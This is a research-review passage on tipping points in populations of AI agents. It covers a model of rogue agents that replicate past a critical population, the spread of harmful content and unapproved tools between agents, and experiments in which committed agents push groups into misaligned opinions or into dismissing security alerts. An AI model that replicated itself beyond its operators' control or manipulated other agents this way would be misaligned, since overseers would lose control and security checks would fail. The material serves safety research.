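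R is also an average, and some agents spread far more harmful content than others. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of harmful content passing between agents, 43% of the agents that caught it well before the end of a run passed it to nobody. The top 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. R eventually fell below 1 because fewer unaffected agents were left to reach. Growth above the threshold is therefore limited, and the total number of affected agents may follow the kind of S-shaped curve that can look sudden.

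The same arithmetic can apply in an ordinary office where no agent misbehaves. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, consider scripts and automations that agents create without the IT department's approval, some of which can create more tools themselves. If the existing stock produces 10% more tools each month and the company retires 5%, the stock grows by at least 5% a month and doubles within about 14 months. Retiring 15% a month would stop the growth, but in their example this still leaves ten unapproved tools per employee, ten times the level without agents. These rates are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast such tools reproduce, and they do not claim that any company has passed the threshold.

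A threshold in R differs from the critical mass in Granovetter's crowd because it doesn't depend on how many agents start. One agent can be enough for a behaviour to spread widely when R is 1.2, but if R is 0.8, even 100 agents lead to only about 500 in total before the behaviour disappears. The number of agents an operator runs matters mainly through the connections between them, so an operator could run a million isolated agents and keep R at zero.

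### Networks that may have no threshold

The calculation above assumes that every agent has a similar number of contacts. In real networks, a few hubs often have far more contacts than the other agents, which can greatly lower the threshold.

In a hypothetical network of 100 agents, 90 have 2 links each and 10 hubs have 42 each, for an average of 6. But if you pick a link at random and follow it to one end, you have a 70% chance of reaching a hub, because hubs hold 420 of the 600 link ends. The agents you reach this way have 30 links on average. Anything that spreads along links therefore tends to reach agents with many links through which it can spread further.

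In a standard model of spread, if every agent has six links, a behaviour can persist only if the rate at which it passes along each link is more than one-sixth of the rate at which agents recover. On the uneven network, the threshold is one-thirtieth of the recovery rate.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied the extreme case in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. A scale-free network has no typical number of links per node, and its largest hubs keep getting larger as the network grows. They found that the threshold disappears in a large enough network of this kind, so something can persist however weakly it spreads.

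De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, apply this result to the agent forum Moltbook, where they analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents over eight months. Activity was very uneven, and a few posts and communities attracted much of the attention. They argue that the forum therefore has no threshold for the spread of information, and that a false claim could persist indefinitely and reach every agent through the hubs.

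If they are right, no level of contagiousness is low enough to be safe. But they make this argument only briefly, in their discussion section, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the uneven activity.

Persisting is also much easier than reaching everyone. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain why computer viruses in the late 1990s survived for months after antivirus software became available, yet infected only a tiny fraction of machines. Their model produces both results. On a scale-free network with an average of six links per node, something that spreads along each link at 5% of the rate at which nodes recover would survive, but in only about one in 400 nodes. It would die out on a network where every node had six links, because that network has a threshold for persistence and the scale-free network doesn't.

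The threshold disappears completely only in an infinitely large network. Real hubs have a limited number of links, so real networks have a threshold, but it can be very low. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* describes a case with about 10,000 nodes where the threshold was close to a tenth of its value on an even network. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, states that models that ignore hubs can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

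The Moltbook data also do not map the network that would matter for spread, namely which agents read and influence which others. De Marzo and colleagues measured comments per post and the numbers of posts and subscribers per community. Most comments replied directly to the original post, and the median discussion depth was only three. Long chains of influence could exist outside the reply threads, but these data do not show them.

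Hubs would matter even on a network that has a threshold. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations containing committed agents, which hold one position whatever the others do. On the most uneven network, committed agents placed at the hubs overturned a convention when they made up 3% of the population. The figure was 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were placed in the least connected positions. A single figure for a population's critical mass can therefore be misleading without a description of who talks to whom.

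### When larger groups are more capable

So far, adding agents or connections has made behaviour spread more easily but has not made any agent more capable. Crawley and Tanaka consider what happens if agents become more capable by working together. In their model of rogue agents that launch more agents, a small group dies out but a large one grows. The derivation shows which assumptions this result depends on.

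They begin with agents that work alone. Let N be the number of agents. In each round, every agent tries to add more agents and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ new agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents disappear, for example because they run out of computing budget or someone shuts them down. The expected change is:

change in N per round = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Suppose each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents disappear each round, so the break-even chance of success is 20%. If agents succeed 10% of the time, the population shrinks by 10% a round. This rate is the same for 16 agents as for 10,000 because gains and losses are both proportional to N, so agents that work alone have no critical mass.

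Now let all N agents work together on one shared attempt each round. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), which depends on the size of the group, and a success adds κ new agents for every existing one. The equation looks almost the same:

change in N per round = N × (κp(N) − μ)

The break-even point is still μ/κ, but a group can now reach it by getting bigger. To find out how big it must get, Crawley and Tanaka need to know how quickly p(N) rises.

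They treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, and make three assumptions. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail. Each extra level multiplies the work by a fixed amount, as the number of branches grows. And the useful work a group can do is proportional to its size. Doubling the group then buys a fixed amount of extra depth, which removes a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. In symbols, if a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀ in tests, then:

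p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

The collaboration gain β measures how much a group benefits from extra members. Each doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In the worked example, a laboratory tests a group of 16 agents and finds a success probability of 0.10, below the break-even value of 0.20. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The table shows the effect of this modest benefit as the group grows, again assuming that a success adds one agent per existing agent and that a fifth of the agents disappear each round.

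| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 32 | 12.2% | −7.8% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −5.7% |
| 128 | 16.3% | −3.7% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −1.7% |
| 512 | 20.3% | +0.3% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

The change from shrinking to growing happens somewhere between 256 and 512 agents. Setting p(N) equal to the break-even value gives the exact point:

critical population = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − break-even))^(1/β) = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

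So a group of 500 copies of the agents the laboratory tested would grow. Halving a population of 2,000 would not stop its growth, because the remaining 1,000 would still be above the threshold.

Doubling the collaboration gain to 0.07 lowers the critical population from about 463 to about 86. This change makes the agents better at sharing work without making them more capable individually. It might happen because someone has given them a better way to pass on discoveries. An upgrade that looks harmless in tests of single agents could therefore allow a much smaller group to reach critical mass.

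The takeoff is gradual at first. A population of 512 grows by only 0.3% in its first round and needs about 75 rounds to double, while one that starts at 10,000 doubles in about eight. Whether this would look sudden depends on whether a round lasts an hour or a month, which the model does not specify. The most dangerous case might be an operator who launches thousands of agents at once, which would skip the slow early growth.

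### How much the figure of 463 can bear

Crawley and Tanaka offer the critical population of 463 as an illustration. It could not be more than that, because the collaboration gain appears in the exponent, so small errors in the gain change the result greatly. They fitted the gain to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a computer-security benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. With everything else in the example unchanged, a gain of 0.025 gives a critical population of about 1,800, and a gain of 0.069 gives about 88.

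Errors in the test result matter almost as much. If the 16 agents had succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would be about 244, and at 8% it would be about 868. Even 900 independent trials would leave a margin of error of around two percentage points, so a laboratory's estimate of the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A more basic weakness is that the model almost guarantees a threshold. As the group grows, p(N) approaches 100%, so a large enough group passes any break-even point below that. The model assumes that enough agents can solve nearly any problem by searching further. If the task has obstacles that no amount of searching can overcome, success might level off at 15%, and the population in the example would shrink at every size.

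Communication could cause the same kind of ceiling. The basic model assumes that agents divide the work efficiently and share what they find, but large groups may duplicate work or overwhelm whoever has to combine the results. Crawley and Tanaka explore this in an appendix:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the group, as N^0.72, the critical population rises from about 463 to about 1,714.
- If a bottleneck makes useful work level off once the group reaches a size of the order of 1,500, the threshold is about 550. But with a collaboration gain below about 0.026, no population grows. The lowest of the fitted gains, 0.025, falls just short.
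- If crowding eventually makes a group less productive, there is an upper threshold as well as a lower one. In their example, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

The last case requires agents that cannot avoid interfering with each other. If a group can leave some members idle or split into teams, adding agents should not make it less productive.

The model also assumes that a constant fraction of agents disappears each round, whatever the size of the population. But a thousand rogue agents should be easier to notice than ten, and defenders who find one may learn how to find the others, so the loss rate could rise as the population grows. If 30% of the agents disappeared each round instead of 20%, the critical population in the example would rise from 463 to about 21,000. Each doubling of the population adds only about two percentage points to the chance of success, so a loss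 rate that rose slightly faster than that would prevent takeoff altogether. The loss rate could also fall with size, if a large group were better at avoiding detection, which would lower the threshold. Crawley and Tanaka note that the loss rate could vary with size, but they do not work out the consequences.

The basic model also assumes unlimited resources. Each success adds the same number of agents per existing agent, however many there already are. In reality, computing power and money would eventually become scarce. Scarcity might not remove the threshold at 463, since a population could pass it long before resources ran short, but the population would then grow only up to some maximum. How harmful that was would depend on the maximum, which the model does not estimate.

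The equation also tracks averages, but each round's shared attempt either succeeds or fails. With the numbers used in the table, a group of 400 would grow to 720 after a success and shrink to 320 after a failure. Chance could therefore push a group over the threshold from below, or cause one that starts above it to die out. The threshold is better thought of as a region where the odds change than as a line, much as random gatherings in Granovetter's city only sometimes riot.

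Data could settle some of these questions, but there is very little. The published security results cover groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. Many different curves fit three points closely but give very different predictions for 500 agents, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating their fits. The benchmark also measures a different task from the one in the model. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study of a third task, reproducing software, in which success kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents up to 1,024. That result supports the general shape of the curve, but not the threshold.

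Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing larger groups because the published security results involved 16 agents, while OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 together on the Navier–Stokes problem. They propose raising the number of agents in steps, in controlled environments, and measuring at each step how much the group's abilities have grown. They do not claim that any existing population is near a takeoff threshold, or even that current agents have one.

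## Why a steady failure rate can look like a sudden one

Visible harm can rise suddenly without a critical mass of agents, or even any contact between them. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a customer's records once in every million uses, and this rate never changes. Its developer tests it 1,000 times before release and almost certainly sees nothing wrong. Once people start using it ten million times a day, about ten customers lose their records every day. The problem seems sudden to the public, even though the agent hasn't changed since it was tested.

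### The arithmetic of rare failures

If each use fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. When uses are independent, n of them in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one failure in n uses = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
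| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The expected number of failures rises in proportion to use, but the chance of seeing at least one goes from 1% to 99% as use grows about 460-fold. If use doubled every nine weeks, as it recently has on OpenRouter, that growth would take about a year and a half.

Passing every test is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it looks. After n tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because an agent with that rate would pass all n tests about 5% of the time. After a thousand clean tests, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses. To have a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure, the developer would need about three million tests. For some rare behaviours, developers can use fewer tests by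 extrapolating from the queries most likely to cause them, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally.

### Small improvements and long tasks

Similar arithmetic can make steady progress look abrupt. If a task has 100 steps and every one must go right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. The next table shows an agent whose error rate halves with each new version.

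| Errors per step | Success on one step | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 96% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 98% | 13% |
| 1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% |

Someone who tested only single steps would see scores rise gradually from 92% to nearly 100%, while someone who tested only whole tasks would see two useless versions and then rapid progress.

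Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task an agent can finish with a given success rate s, when it gets each step right with probability p:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

Better accuracy makes accidents rarer, but it also makes frauds and cyberattacks that take many steps more likely to succeed. In the table, cutting the error rate per step from 4% to 1% makes a 100-step attack about 22 times as likely to succeed. Criminals can also try again. If failed attempts cost nothing and alert nobody, 100 attempts with a 1.7% chance each give an 82% chance of at least one success. An agent that fails 98% of the time is useless to most honest customers but may be good enough for a criminal, so harmful uses of a new ability could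 come before most legitimate ones.

Real agents do not follow the formula closely. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of requests to software services, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual segments. At that rate, the formula predicts 35% success over a chain of 20 segments, but the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that some models do worse than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22% of those.

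Models can do worse than predicted, and one reason is that earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment was getting fewer than half of its totals right. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation history, the models made more errors of their own. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

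It is hard to tell even whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that the rate is constant, but in 2026 he concluded that it falls as the task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data cannot support that conclusion either. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 1% chance. The average rate starts at 5.5%, but after 20 steps most of the hard tasks have failed, so the rate among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, even though it has not changed in any single task. In Zhao's experiments, asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared.

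*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law. The formula explains why success on long tasks can rise steeply, but it predicts the timing of that rise poorly. If harmful tasks behave like those in APIFlow-Bench, agents will complete long ones earlier than the formula predicts.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

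AI researchers have already had a similar argument about whether larger models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. In that argument, scale meant the amount of computation used to train a model.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If that were also true of dangerous abilities, tests on small models would give no warning.

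They also noted that many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, which could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer even while their scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, since jumps also appeared on tests where models only had to choose between options.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring is the main reason some abilities seem "emergent", meaning that they appear suddenly as models grow. If a model must get all five digits of an answer right, 50% accuracy per digit gives a score of 3%, 80% gives 33% and 95% gives 77%. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a steady improvement. They also asked many more questions and found that small models with apparent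 scores of zero were getting a few answers right, just as a large enough test will catch a rare failure. On BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable pass mark. They claimed only that some reported jumps were mirages, and said that language models might still have emergent abilities.

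Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of exam questions and maths problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored two of these sets by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which has no pass mark, and still found the threshold.

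Chance in training can also make a gradual trend look like a jump. Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of different sizes, varying only the random starting point among models of the same size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data and those that had not. Above a minimum size, the odds of success rose gradually with size. But a company that trained only one model of each size could see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the increase in size had produced the ability.

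Smoother measures don't always make forecasting easy. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how likely a model finds the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts better by giving small models help with the test, so that they score above zero and reveal a trend. In one version, a stronger model that can see the solution influences each word the small models choose. Fitted only to the small models' scores, this version predicted a much larger model's unaided score of 25.9% on a maths test to within 3 percentage points, while the standard method's prediction was 13 points too low.

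By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had concluded that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers still do not know which jumps reflect a real change in how a model works. Many parts of a model can each change gradually and together produce a sharp change in what it can do.

An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right way to measure harm. A thief with 11 of the 12 characters in a password cannot log in. In such cases the damage itself jumps, even though the skill behind it grows smoothly. But a researcher who measured the skill character by character could anticipate the jump.

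### Late and missing reports

Even when harm grows smoothly, slow and incomplete reporting can make it look sudden. Suppose a regulator's latest reports show five agent failures in a month. If only one victim in 100 reports a failure, there were 500 that month. If reports take 27 weeks to arrive and failures double every nine weeks, failures have since doubled three times, to 4,000 a month.

Then a newspaper runs a story about the problem, and one in ten victims starts reporting immediately. The regulator now receives 400 reports a month, 80 times as many as in the file, although failures have grown only eightfold. These figures are invented, but any long delay in reporting has this effect while failures are growing fast. Such a delay would also make the change in a population of agents that has passed its critical mass look more sudden than it was.

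Some of the delay can begin in the agent's own work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that agents often cannot detect their first error, so they build on it. A user who reads only the final result may learn of the mistake much later, or never.

### When failures are not independent

The rare-failure formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when many agents run on the same model. Stein warns that a single bad update to a widely used model could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure.

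Two hypothetical services each have ten million uses a day and average ten failures a day. In the first, failures are independent, so most days have between 5 and 15, and a day with more than 30 should come about once in 30,000 years. In the second, independent faults cause only five failures a day, but on one day in 1,000 a bad update causes 5,000 more, which adds another five a day on average. About once every three years, then, the second service has roughly 5,000 failures in a day, which might overwhelm a support team that could easily handle ten.

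A standard formula shows how little correlation this takes. If ρ is the correlation between any two uses, then:

variance of daily failures = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the second service, the correlation ρ is only about 0.00025, but with ten million uses that is enough to make the typical spread of daily failures 50 times as large. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation by comparing agents in pairs.

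Correlation also makes large tests less informative. A developer could run the second service for a month, with 300 million uses, and still have only a 3% chance of seeing a bad update. More uses on the same day would hardly help, because they would all run on the same version of the model. The developer needs to test each update before it reaches everyone.

Contact between agents can raise the failure rate itself. If closer connections raise the reproduction number of a bad plan (the average number of other agents that each affected agent passes it to) from 0.5 to 0.9, failures per million uses rise fivefold, while the rate measured in tests of single agents stays the same.

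People change how they use agents, too. After months without trouble, a company may stop checking an agent's work and give it access to more important systems, so the same error rate causes more damage. Users may also learn which requests go wrong and avoid them, which would reduce the harm. Attackers look for requests that make an agent fail. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary requests might occur almost every time with the right wording, and if someone publishes that wording, the old failure rate no longer predicts how often the agent will fail.

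## Do AI agents tip in experiments?

In 2026, two teams ran similar attacks on small populations of AI agents. Both added committed agents, which never change their position, and later removed them. The remaining agents stayed where the attack had pushed them in one experiment but drifted back in the other. A population has passed a tipping point only if it doesn't drift back, so this difference matters a great deal for the claim that interacting agents can have a critical mass.

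### Fifty agents that stayed tipped

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". All the agents in a group ran on the same language model. At each step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and asked which one it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, including its own previous answer, and received no reward for agreeing. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

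On some pairs of options, a group's starting split decided the outcome. Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Evenly divided groups always moved to self-identification. When 70% of the agents started in favor of biological sex classification, some groups settled on it and others on self-identification. When 90% did, nearly every group settled on it. These groups were bistable, meaning they could settle on either position under conditions that were identical except for their history. On energy, by contrast, groups running on the same model ended up supporting renewables wherever they started.

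The attacks followed the same pattern. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents committed to biological sex classification, 41% of the enlarged group. The 50 ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the committed agents left. On energy, the 50 ordinary agents returned to renewables once they were alone again, even after the researchers had added 225 committed agents.

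De Marzo and colleagues also raised and lowered the number of committed agents in small steps. On the gender question, the group switched at a different number when it was rising than when it was falling, which is hysteresis. This test is less convincing than the removal test because the group had only 50 update steps to settle after each change. If a step means one agent's answer, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent answered about once between changes. Even a group with a single stable state could then have responded late and switched at different points.

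In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group holds whichever of two opinions it would not have reached if it had started evenly split. One such pair is preferring cats or preferring dogs. The agents stated opinions but took no actions.

### When a group has two stable states

One formula fitted the agents' answers well for almost all models and opinions. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, which is 1 if everyone supports opinion A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. The chance that an agent picks A is then:

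P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias towards A.

If an answer of A counts as 1 and an answer of B as −1, the average answer is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(β(m + h)). The group stops drifting when the average answer matches the balance of opinion that the agents are looking at:

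m = tanh(β(m + h))

Plotted on a graph, the equation's left side is a straight diagonal line and its right side is an S-curve. The group can stay at any point where they cross. A shallow curve crosses the diagonal once, but a steep one can cross it three times. In that case, the two outer crossings are stable and the middle one is the threshold between them.

When β = 2 and h = 0.1, a mild bias towards A, the crossings are at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. If fewer than 60% of the agents start on B, the group tends to drift until nearly all of them support A. If more than 60% start on B, it tends to drift until about 96% support B, despite the agents' bias towards A.

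A stronger bias raises the S-curve, and the two lower crossings move towards each other until they merge and vanish. At the moment they merge, the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1. The slope of tanh(β(m + h)) is β(1 − tanh²(β(m + h))), and at a crossing the tanh equals m, so:

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

Rearranging the equation for a resting point gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the value of m gives the boundary:

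largest bias with two stable states = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. An agent with that much bias picks its favoured opinion about 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. If the bias is any stronger, the group has only one stable state. If β is 1 or less, the slope never exceeds 1, so the group has only one stable state however weak the bias is.

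The same reasoning predicts how many committed agents it takes to tip a group. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group of 50 that supports A should tip once 15 agents committed to B join it. Removing those 15 would not return the group to A unless someone also added about six agents committed to A.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of opinion pairs were on the two-state side of the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the boundary directly, they took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The groups mostly stayed there when the formula predicted a second stable state and returned to the favoured side when it did not.

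These results suggest that the problem could grow as models and groups get larger. Within each of three model families, the larger model usually had a higher β than the smaller one. In tests with groups of 20 to 500 agents, β held steady or rose with group size while bias tended to fall, which makes a second stable state more likely. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved some pairs across the boundary, so the percentages depend on the prompt as well as the model.

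### Twelve agents that recovered

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) tested groups of 12 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent chose whether to escalate a security alert about a large data transfer to a human or dismiss it. In every round, the researchers drew 12 random pairs. Paired agents chose without seeing each other's current choice, then recorded both choices. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The prompt offered 100 points for matching a partner and deducted 50 for differing, so these agents had an explicit reason to conform.

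Contact changed the agents' judgement before any attack. Two of the alerts described the same approved backup, except that in one a minor log line was missing and in the other it had arrived late. Agents on their own dismissed the missing-line alert about 39% of the time and the complete-record alert about 34% of the time. In groups, the figures were about 26% and 54%. A test of single agents would have given the impression that the two alerts were almost equally likely to be dismissed, and would have put them in the wrong order. (The difference between agents on their own nearly disappears if the prompt lists dismissal first.)

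After 15 rounds, Magistrali and Shani replaced some of the agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert. When six of the 12 agents were committed, the remaining agents' average chance of dismissing the complete-record alert rose from 53–54% to 66–70%. The researchers ended some attacks after five rounds and others after 30, by replacing the committed agents with fresh agents. Thirty rounds later the averages were 52.9% and 53.1%, so the longer attack had no more lasting effect than the shorter one.

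The fresh agents had empty memories, which probably helped the groups recover. In a harder test, the committed agents left and no new agents replaced them, so the six remaining agents could learn only from each other. Their average over four runs returned to 53.5%, but only one of the four groups finished within five percentage points of its starting level.

All four groups also relapsed between 48 and 56 rounds after the attack, with at least five of the six agents dismissing the alert for three rounds in a row. If each agent independently dismissed the alert 54% of the time, a group would have about a one in five chance of such a streak during the test. Agents influence each other, which makes streaks more common, so the relapses do not show that a second stable state exists, but they are a good reason to repeat the test with more and larger groups.

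The researchers counted a group as "captured" after a similar streak, when at least three-quarters of its ordinary agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. All eight groups in one set of attacks met this definition within 60 rounds, but so did one of eight groups that nobody attacked. An operator who set an alarm at that level could mistake fluctuations around a group's only stable state for a sudden takeover.

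### Forecasting an attack from ordinary logs

Magistrali and Shani predicted how far groups would move under attack from records of groups that nobody had attacked. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect decisions by agents with full memories, and sort them by how many of the five remembered partners dismissed the alert. Average the chance of dismissal for each number. For the missing-line alert, these averages were 21%, 22%, 27%, 35%, 49% and 66% for zero to five dismissals.
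2. Work out how often an agent would meet a dismissal during an attack. If k of the N agents are committed and the ordinary agents dismiss at rate m, the chance is (k + (N − k − 1)m)/(N − 1), because an agent never meets itself.
3. Find the value of m that reproduces itself. If ordinary agents dismiss at that rate, the memories they form lead them to dismiss at that same rate.

Without an attack, ordinary agents' rate of dismissing the missing-line alert sustains itself at about 25%. With six committed agents, it sustains itself at about 48%. At that rate, ordinary agents would see their partners dismiss the alert about 76% of the time, and those memories would lead them to keep dismissing it about 48% of the time.

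The researchers wrote down forecasts for the complete-record alert at three attack sizes before running the attacks. They used a slightly simpler version of the formula in step two. Without an attack, the level was about 54%.

| Committed agents among 12 | Forecast rate of dismissal | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

These results are impressive, but the researchers chose this kind of model after seeing attacks with one, three and six committed agents. Their target was also generous, since they counted a forecast as a success if it came within five percentage points. Guessing 65% every time would also have passed, though its average error would have been about five times as large. In groups of up to 48 agents, the forecasts still met the target but were usually a little too high.

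The researchers needed records from interacting agents. When they instead used measurements of how a single agent responded to invented memories, they overestimated the attack-free level by 18 percentage points.

The method did much worse on the missing-line alert, where it underestimated the attack's effect. In the last three rounds of a 30-round attack, ordinary agents dismissed the alert about 60% of the time, while the forecast was 48%. In response to the same number of dismissals, they dismissed it more often than their behaviour without an attack implied.

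### Why they infer one stable state

The same records show how steeply the agents' response rises with the share of dismissals in memory. For the missing-line alert, the largest step is from 49% to 66%, when remembered dismissals go from four to five. One more dismissal raises the share by a fifth, so the slope there is five times the step, or about 0.86. For the complete-record alert, the largest slope is 0.904.

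Suppose two groups face the complete-record alert and their dismissal rates differ by ten percentage points. If the slope is never more than 0.904, the memories formed at those rates lead to new rates that differ by at most about nine points, then about eight, and so on until the groups meet, so there can be only one stable state. This agrees with the derivation above, where a second stable state required β, the steepest slope of the S-curve, to exceed 1.

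The estimated slope of 0.904 is uncertain. When Magistrali and Shani recalculated it from resampled records, the 95% interval ran from 0.783 to 1.021, so the data do not quite rule out a slope above 1. The largest step also depends on only 185 decisions, those made with the rarest kind of memory, five dismissals out of five.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every agent is always at the steepest part of the curve. In practice agents have a mixture of memories, which evens out the slope. Without an attack, the steepest slope that a group could reach was about 0.61, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.67. If the fitted curve is right, it is fairly safe to conclude that there is only one stable state. It is less certain that a curve fitted to attack-free records still describes agents under attack, and the missing-line alert suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

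Attack-free records could also fail to reveal a tipping point. The researchers tested their method on an invented population with two stable states and a curve with a maximum slope of 2.67. They correctly predicted that an attack would have a lasting effect when the attack-free sample included the steep part of the curve, but the curve looked flat when the sample left that part out. A group that nearly always agrees on the safe answer produces few records of what its agents do when most of their partners choose the unsafe one.

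### Overturning an established convention

A third line of research supports the view that agents can tip, using the naming game, in which pairs of agents score points if they say the same word. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that a whole population can settle on one word, and that enough agents committed to another word can then switch the population to it. Passaro and colleagues report that the share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, and compare this with 25% in an experiment on people.

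Passaro and colleagues simulated the game with up to 100,000 agents, using tables of how four language models respond to every possible memory. In groups of 10,000 where any agent could meet any other, the typical share of agents needed to overturn a model's preferred convention was 17% for GPT-4o, 24% for Llama 3.1 70B, 29% for Phi-4 and 44% for QwQ-32B. When each agent had only four contacts, the share fell to 13% for Phi-4 but rose to 31% for Llama.

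Even the less preferred word usually stayed in use once every agent had adopted it. For example, overturning GPT-4o's less preferred conventions typically took committed agents making up 10% of the population. If either word can stay in use without committed agents, the population has two stable states, and a switch should last after the committed agents leave. For two of Llama's word pairs, however, one of the two conventions collapsed without any committed agents. Some other conventions lasted until at least 95% of the population was committed to the alternative, mostly when the committed agents had few contacts.

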